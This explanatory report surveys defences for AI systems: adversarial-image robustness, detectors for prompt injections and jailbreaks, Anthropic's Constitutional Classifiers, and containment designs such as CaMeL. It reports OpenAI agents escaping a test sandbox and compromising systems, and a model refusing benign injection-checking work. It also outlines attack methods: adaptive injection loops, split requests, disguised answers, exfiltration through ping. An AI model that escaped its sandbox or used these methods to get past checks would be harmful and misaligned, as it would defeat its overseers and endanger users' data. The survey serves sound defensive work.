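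Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a set limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and adds results from stronger attacks when someone finds them. The table gives the best robust accuracy on three image collections and, for comparison, the best accuracy of any ordinary model on unaltered images.

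| Collection | Largest change to each colour value | Best robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8 steps out of 255 | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 steps out of 255 | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4 steps out of 255 | 71.0% | 91.0% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the CIFAR-10 record with a model trained on 300 million artificial images. The ImageNet figure, apparently still the highest published, comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a billion-weight model and more than a billion images to beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points. The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the CIFAR results, because the attacker could change each pixel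 value only half as much on ImageNet.

A later method, MeanSparse, briefly seemed to do better on CIFAR-10. It smooths out small variations inside an already robust model, and it scored 75.28% against the standard attacks. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, just below the record, because an attack designed for it was more successful. Classifiers therefore need to be tested with attacks designed for them as much as detectors do.

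Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will make image classifiers as robust as humans. They estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90% however much developers spent. Matching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

In a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack has changed the rest so much that the official label no longer fits. So 73.7% is about 16 points below human performance, and 26 below a perfect score.

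Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they made about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models were 13 percentage points behind.

Some of that gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker designs. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar design, the average loss across all the robust models was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For an invoice checker that is rarely attacked, the extra everyday errors could easily cost more than the attacks would.

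### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In principle, a detector avoids this loss of accuracy, because the company can keep its most accurate classifier and run the detector alongside it. Researchers therefore continue to propose new detectors, and more of these researchers now test against adaptive attackers. *USAD* (2026) tests a statistical detector against an attack that raises the classifier's error and lowers the detector's score at the same time, much like the formula from 2017. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one classifier to another, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also include attacks that take the detector into account. *FeatureLens* (2025), which checks 51 simple properties of an image such as edges and textures, reports results for three standard attacks on the classifier.

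No detector from these two years appears to have withstood an adaptive attack designed by independent researchers. Tests by a detector's own designers are weaker evidence because the designers may give up on an attack too early.

One of the most informative recent results is a partial failure that Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report for their own detector in *Learning to Verify*. They train a copy of the classifier on images that fool the original and are also hard for the copy. The trained copy, called a verifier, then checks each of the original's answers. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier assigns a low probability to that label, the system rejects the image. They set the threshold so that the system rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

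They then attacked the classifier and the verifier together. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

| Collection | Every colour value may change by up to 8 steps | Total distance may be up to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

The verifier improves on older detectors. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older types in the same way, with changes of up to 8 steps, 97–100% of the images evaded detection. The improvement came almost entirely from training the verifier against attacks that targeted it. Without that training, 99.8% of the images evaded detection in one CIFAR-10 test.

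The verifier had seen only attacks of the first kind during training, which may explain why it did so badly against the second on two of the collections. The two limits also allow different amounts of change. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 steps adds up to a distance of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 gives the attacker more freedom than the 8-step limit. On the larger STL-10 photographs, at their original size, the same 8 steps add up to about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 gives the attacker less freedom.

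These results easily pass Tramèr's check. Adding up the errors on CIFAR-10 as he did suggests that the system handles at least 30% of images at 8 steps, which implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4 steps. Researchers had reached 79% by 2021, so the claim is modest enough to be credible.

The CIFAR-10 record holder does better at the same limit without any detector. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can make it mislabel about 26% of images, including the 6% it gets wrong anyway. Against the verifier, 57% of the images that fooled the classifier got through, even though the attacker had to obtain a specific wrong label. The record holder is a much larger model with far more training data, so this doesn't show that verifiers are a bad idea. But a company that expects determined attackers and can afford a robust classifier would currently get more protection from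 it than from adding a detector to an ordinary classifier.

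## Detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks

Prompt injections are hard to detect because attackers can phrase them in many ways and harmless emails often contain instructions too, such as a colleague's request to forward a file. The 2017 tests showed that attackers who know about a detector for adversarial images can usually get past it, and researchers have since tested whether the same is true for text.

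### Before, after or inside the model

The company could place a detector at several points around its email assistant.

| Position | What the detector reads | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The email or the user's request | Can stop an attack before the model acts | Can't see how the model would respond |
| After the model | The answer or planned action | Can catch harmful output however the attacker phrased the request | An attacker can ask for the answer in disguise |
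| Around the model | The request and answer together | Makes disguised answers easier to recognise | Costs more computing |
| Inside the model | The model's internal numbers | Adds almost no computing | Needs access to those numbers |

The simplest detectors look for suspicious phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the phrase rules of a free tool on 8,276 attacks from other researchers' collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of the subtler ones. Many other detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. A developer can also ask a large general-purpose model to judge each text against a written policy, which takes no training but costs more per text.

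A detector inside the model uses the numbers that each layer produces for every token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of internal numbers, w holds the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The model has already calculated a, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate detector.

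Attackers who can see a model's internal numbers can evade these detectors as well. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called HiddenDetect, set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, against jailbreaks adapted to evade it. It caught almost none of them on one small model and few on another. Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's internal numbers change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adapted attacks on one model, but they designed those attacks themselves. Customers of a commercial model can't normally see its internal numbers, which makes this kind of attack harder.

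### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each text a score, and the company sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt injection detector for web pages at two thresholds. When the detector read pages in Markdown, a simple text format, the ordinary threshold wrongly flagged 7.40% of harmless pages. The published scores imply that it caught about 94% of injections. A stricter threshold reduced the false positives to 0.88% but caught about 84% of injections.

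Harmless requests that contain alarming words are a common cause of false alarms. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for uses much the same words as a thief. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should test detectors on such requests separately, because a detector with a low false-positive rate on everyday text can still block many of them.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

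*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences added warnings to the model's instructions, others trained the model to resist known attacks, and four were detectors that filter text.

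To attack the filters, the researchers had a language model write an injection, tried it on the protected agent, and gave the model the results so that it could write a better one. They repeated this up to 800 times for each task. The table shows the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard injection not adapted to the defence.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
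|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was best at stopping attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work but stopped few attacks. Many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's own task, such as a record that company policy required. A detector strict enough to flag these would also flag many genuine workplace messages.

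The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without any detector, close to the 71% against Gemini with PIGuard. All of these models are more than a year old.

Nasr and colleagues made assumptions that favour the attacker. They allowed ample computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They also gave the attack program the detector's classification and confidence score after every try.

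The feedback probably matters more than the computing power, since successful attacks on the filters typically took only a few dozen tries. Someone who emails the company's assistant would normally see neither the detector's verdict nor its score. But of the four detectors, only Model Armor was proprietary. An attacker who guesses that the company uses one of the others could practise on a private copy and send only the finished email.

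Keeping part of a defence secret didn't help much either. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time, with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the email probably caused it. On one model, the attack program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but weren't told whether it had a defence. People and the program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against every combination, while the program succeeded against 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program had only one run. The best individual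 to attempt all 29 succeeded against 75%.

Using several detectors together can help against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. In a very small test, Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that analyses writing style. That detector caught none, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. But Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past combinations of filters.

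### Injections found on live websites

Researchers wrote most of the injections in earlier tests. BrowseSafe++ (October 2026) consists mainly of real ones. Chen and colleagues, some of them at the AI search company Perplexity, gathered pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the page around it to remove private information. They also made a copy of each page without the injection. This produced 32,187 pairs of pages, to which they added 6,488 from an earlier collection.

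Each attacked page is paired with a harmless copy that differs only in lacking the injection, which helps to train a detector. If all the attacked pages were forum posts and all the harmless ones were news articles, a detector might learn to recognise forums instead of injections. The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion weights, to classify each page correctly and to give the attacked page a higher score than its harmless copy.

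They compared it with general-purpose models that had only a written policy to follow. The table gives the share of injections caught, calculated from the published scores, followed by the share of harmless pages wrongly flagged. An accessibility tree is the simplified version of a page that screen readers use.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98%, 1.35% | 94%, 7.40% | 92%, 5.77% |
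| GPT-6 Astra | 97%, 14.32% | 97%, 15.10% | 96%, 13.82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80%, 4.03% | 77%, 3.77% | 77%, 4.84% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more injections than BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, in two of the three formats, but it raised at least twice as many false alarms in every format. BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19–181 for the leading general-purpose models.

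The comparison somewhat favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection includes only pages that the browser agent's existing detector flagged or that contained one of 25 kinds of suspicious wording. All the detectors in the table might do worse on injections subtle enough to escape both checks.

Chen and colleagues also had 15 models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had recognised the injection as an attack when asked in a separate test. So asking a model to check a page before it starts work could prevent some of these attacks. But a good score on a detection test doesn't show that a model will resist injections while it works.

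### What adaptation did to the real injections

The researchers first replayed the injections from live websites without changing them. Across seven agents, the injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of 1,024 tasks. The researchers then let a program revise each injection up to 63 times, based on what the agent had done. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and to 95.41% against Kimi K2, the least resistant.

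Attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change the agent's answer than when they had to change something else, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, the success rates were 40.57% and 7.90% respectively. An attacker targeting the email assistant would therefore find it easier to cause a misleading summary than an unauthorised email, though the summary might do less harm.

The researchers then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and ran the attacks again.

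| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completed its task when nobody attacked | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but this figure poorly predicted its performance against an attacker who kept trying. After 64 attempts, it had reduced the attacker's success rate by only about 9 percentage points, though it raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. It also blocked some harmless pages, so the agent failed at more of its ordinary tasks.

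Seven more attempts would hardly hinder an attacker who can rent the same agent and practise on it. The extra work matters more if the attacker has to send each attempt to a real inbox and guess how the company's assistant reacted, because they might give up or get caught before succeeding.

### Thousands of false alarms for each hundred attacks

When attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, as with the company's 1,000 daily emails. Suppose an assistant reads one million web pages and 100 of them contain an injection (an assumed figure, since nobody knows the true number). Suppose also that the detector matches BrowseSafe-Guard's results on HTML, catching 98% of injections and wrongly flagging 1.35% of harmless pages.

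true alarms = 100 × 0.98 = 98

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0135 ≈ 13,500

Only about one alarm in 140 would be real. Checking every alarm would take a person about 450 hours at two minutes each. GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate on HTML would produce about 143,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless page in 10,000.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million pages contained an injection, the same detector would raise about 9,800 true alarms and 13,400 false ones. A detector that would overwhelm a company receiving few attacks can therefore give useful alerts to a company receiving many.

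A company can avoid the review by blocking every flagged page automatically, but then the assistant can't use about one harmless page in 74. That may be acceptable for web searches, where another page often has the same information. It would be worse for email, where the blocked message might be a customer's order.

Chen and colleagues searched for injections using the browser agent's detector and the list of suspicious wording, which together produced about 1.09 million different candidate pages. Three language models then examined these pages more carefully and agreed that 58,036, or 5.3%, contained an injection. This shows that a first search can bring in a lot of harmless material. The figures don't give the detector's false-positive rate, because many of the pages came from the wording list and the models may have missed some attacks.

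### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for detectors comes from jailbreaks on a few dangerous topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak methods, and train two detectors on the results. One detector checks each request, and the other rescores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. If a new danger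 appears, the developers can revise the list and generate new training examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions about a topic. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the detector flagged an answer.

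However, the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, too much for commercial use. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. These results are encouraging, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the early version.

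### The cheaper 2026 system

Testers later found two general weaknesses in the original design. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model put back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer in a way that was hard for a detector to recognize from the answer alone. Both approaches can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such attack and to 32.3% with another.

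Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, responded with a detector that reads the request and answer together. This needed 50% more computing, so they added a first check that uses less computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the detector. In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate detector. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. This works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

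| System | Computing cost, with the previous system as 100 | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported. The final system also refused only one request in 2,000 when Anthropic ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

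There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. But at the previous system's rate, that many attempts would have turned up only about four flaws, so the difference could partly be luck.

### Automated attacks on the classifiers

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with a first check that uses little compute, but experts outside the programme found several. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that finding the jailbreaks took substantial effort and automated tools.

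In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. By its count, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and found only one fully successful method. The automated attack also beat the detector that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which describes the attack, reports that the attacker needs to see only whether the system blocked each prompt. Hiding the detector's confidence score is therefore not enough to stop the attack.

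Earlier jailbreaks often made the model much less capable, which gave defenders some protection even when an attack succeeded. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) describes an attack that removed most of that protection for an attacker with enough resources. The attack got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed detector on three Claude models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%.

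Detectors still make attacks take more effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's experts had broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried. For one model, this took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Davies attributes such gains to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models.

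More recent tests also showed large differences between developers. In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under the same conditions to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. That amount would deter many people, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

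### Why detection works better on narrow topics

Very few people ask a chatbot about making nerve agents, so a detector for that topic can let almost all traffic through. The developer can set a sensitive threshold and still refuse only one request in 2,000. A detector for prompt injections has to examine every email and web page the AI system processes, and many of these contain legitimate instructions.

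The topic of a jailbreak limits how well an attacker can disguise the output. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs an answer that contains the necessary technical details, and a detector can look for those. But a prompt injection may only tell the assistant to forward a message, which looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it.

Someone building a weapon also needs many correct answers, while someone sending a prompt injection may need to succeed only once. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the weapon builder's difficulty with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The true chance could be much higher, because real attackers can retry and a universal jailbreak helps with every step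 at once.

Harmful requests are harder to distinguish from harmless ones in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Anthropic (2026) says it makes its cybersecurity detectors block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes additional safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Such caution may hinder defenders. When Chen and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to check HTML pages for injections, it refused to examine 42% of the pages that contained them and 18% of the harmless ones, though the study doesn't establish whether these safeguards caused the refusals.

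### How account bans help

A provider can also count alarms for each account instead of judging every request separately. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and a customer sends 1,000 of them. If false alarms are independent, the customer has about a 39% chance of at least one, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. A provider that banned people after a single alarm would therefore lose many innocent customers.

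An automated attack that learns from blocked prompts has to get many prompts blocked, which should make its account stand out. Such an attack is therefore less of a threat to a provider that watches for repeated alarms than to one that only blocks individual requests. But a legitimate user, such as a toxicologist, might also set off the detector every day, so a person should review an account before the provider bans it.

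Attackers can spread their attempts across many accounts, as the companies that copied Claude did. This makes the attack more expensive and gives the provider other evidence to look for, such as shared payment details. But the added expense and evidence won't stop someone who develops a jailbreak on one set of accounts and then uses it on another.

Account bans are much less effective against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because a person who sends an email containing an injection usually has no account with the AI provider. The alert is instead tied to the account of the company that received the email. That company can block the sender, but a new email address costs almost nothing.

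## Limiting the damage when an attack gets through

Detectors miss some attacks, so a careful company also limits what an attack can do once the model follows the attacker's instructions. Operating systems have long treated every program as possibly hostile and restricted the files it can open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, among others, applies the same approach to AI agents. It proposes treating the model as a component that might do anything and surrounding it with ordinary software that checks each action before it happens.

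### Which permissions a thief needs

Suppose an attacker emails a company's AI assistant hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that this kind of theft works only if the assistant can read text from the attacker, open private data and send something out. Removing any one of these three permissions stops the theft.

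| Permission removed | Why the contract is safe | What the company loses | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from outsiders | The instructions never arrive | Most of the assistant's purpose | Nothing by this route |
| Opening company files | The assistant can't get the contract | Replies that draw on those files | Send out other emails from the inbox |
| Sending anything out | The contract can't leave | Automatic replies, web images and links | Produce a misleading summary or draft |

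An email assistant has to read outside mail, so the best permission to remove is its ability to send. It can still draft messages for an employee to check and send. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave.

It is hard to find every route by which data can leave a system. The Superhuman assistant leaked mail by loading images. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but not before "ping", which checks whether a server is reachable. Ping looks up the server's name, which transmits that name, so an injection could hide a stolen key in it. Blocking all outgoing connections except those on a short list is therefore safer than blocking only the known routes.

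### Least privilege, isolation and confirmation

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents. In at least six, the agent had more access than it needed, and in all eleven, information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. The researchers chose the cases to support their argument, so these counts don't show how common each failure is.

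Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent gets a new job with every request. A company could give its assistant read-only access for summaries and add other permissions when a task needs them, but nobody has a reliable way to work out the right permissions from a request in plain English.

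Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own limits on files and network connections. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, the file limit stops a coding agent from reading keys outside its project, and the network limit stops it from sending data to an unapproved server. A sandbox protects other systems only to the extent that it is separate from them. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox through infrastructure it shared with other systems, and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

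A company can also require a person to approve risky actions, but if the requests are frequent, people start approving them without reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest letting the agent read low-risk data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before changes inside the user's own workspace that rely on untrusted data, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The email assistant would then interrupt an employee before a payment but not before a calendar search.

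### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, enforces such limits without relying on a model to recognise an attack. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

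1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, find Bob's address in it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns Bob's address, and the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
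4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything the program derives from it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule written in code for that tool. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Hidden instructions in the email may cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but it can do nothing else. It can't forward the inbox, because the program contains no such step.

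The tags fix a weakness in a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which had the two models but no tags. In that design, an attacker could have replaced Bob's address, and the assistant would have sent the message to the attacker even though its plan was sound.

### How many tasks CaMeL fails to complete

In CaMeL, the privileged model has to write the whole program before the email is opened. If the email says that Bob's address is in an attachment, a normal agent can open the attachment, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allowed for it.

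Most tests of this drawback use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks to which researchers can add injections. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests found much lower rates. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) used the full set, while *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the 16 banking tasks.

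| Test | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o mini | 30% | 64% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 38% | 67% with CaMeL's policies off |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 71% with CaMeL's policies off |

All of these tests come from people developing alternatives to CaMeL, and the banking figures have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. But in every test, CaMeL failed most tasks when its policies were on.

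The policies seem to account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Turning them on roughly halved the number of tasks completed, while successful attacks in the banking tests fell from 5 of 622 to none of 588. Most attacks failed even without the policies because they needed an action that the program didn't contain. However, AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, so its attacks don't show how well an attack designed against a CaMeL program would work.

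CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, without policies, on industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also takes more computing. Tallam and Miller estimate that it doubles the number of model calls, and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

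### What CaMeL does and doesn't guarantee

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add an action to the program, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so a hostile email can still produce a false summary. An attacker can also influence a choice that the program already contains. For example, if the program pays any invoice that the quarantined model classifies as genuine, the attacker only has to get a fake one misclassified.

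The guarantee also offers little protection if the user's request is too open-ended. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which let the attacker choose the action.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL tags a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged because of one. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" without a tag, and sending it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also lets the privileged model try again after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated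 attempts can reveal the rest.

Finally, someone has to write a correct policy for every tool, and a large company could have hundreds of policies to maintain. *SPA* (2026), which extends this kind of protection to agents that keep information between requests, notes that the guarantees depend on each policy being correct.

### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It got the data from a database agent and pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as instructions from its user, including an injection from the database, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

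Multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The added security lowered the task completion rate by about 3 more percentage points in the industrial test.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter and wrote a computer-checked proof of the interpreter's security properties. Randori completed 65–75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't stop this, because the user asked the agent to trust that file.

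*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT detects a missing approval at the start and has the model repair the program, whereas CaMeL would detect it only on reaching the disconnection step, after running all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing an incident ticket, which is hard to express in CaMeL's policies.

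*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for every window or pop-up that might appear. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

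The nearest thing to a commercial deployment of CaMeL is in Google's Chrome browser. Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto an agent's actions. The critic receives only a description of each proposed action, not the web page, which makes it harder to attack. But it still relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to its task.

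### Checking outputs with ordinary code

A fixed check in ordinary code is much simpler than CaMeL. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested one that scans a chatbot's answers for secrets. They put three made-up credentials in the chatbot's instructions and had an attack program try to extract them. The program sent ten prompts per round, improving on whatever had worked best. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

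| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's input as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Held for 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Held for 500 rounds |

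The output filter blocks any answer that contains a piece of the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included it three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.)

The result depends heavily on secrets that a program can recognise exactly. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact matches. If the chatbot had written a secret in a simple code or spelled it out with spaces, the filter would have let it through and the test would have recorded no leak. The attack program also used these scores to choose which prompts to improve, and they did little to steer it towards disguised answers. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses disguised and reworded leaks. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of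 testing.

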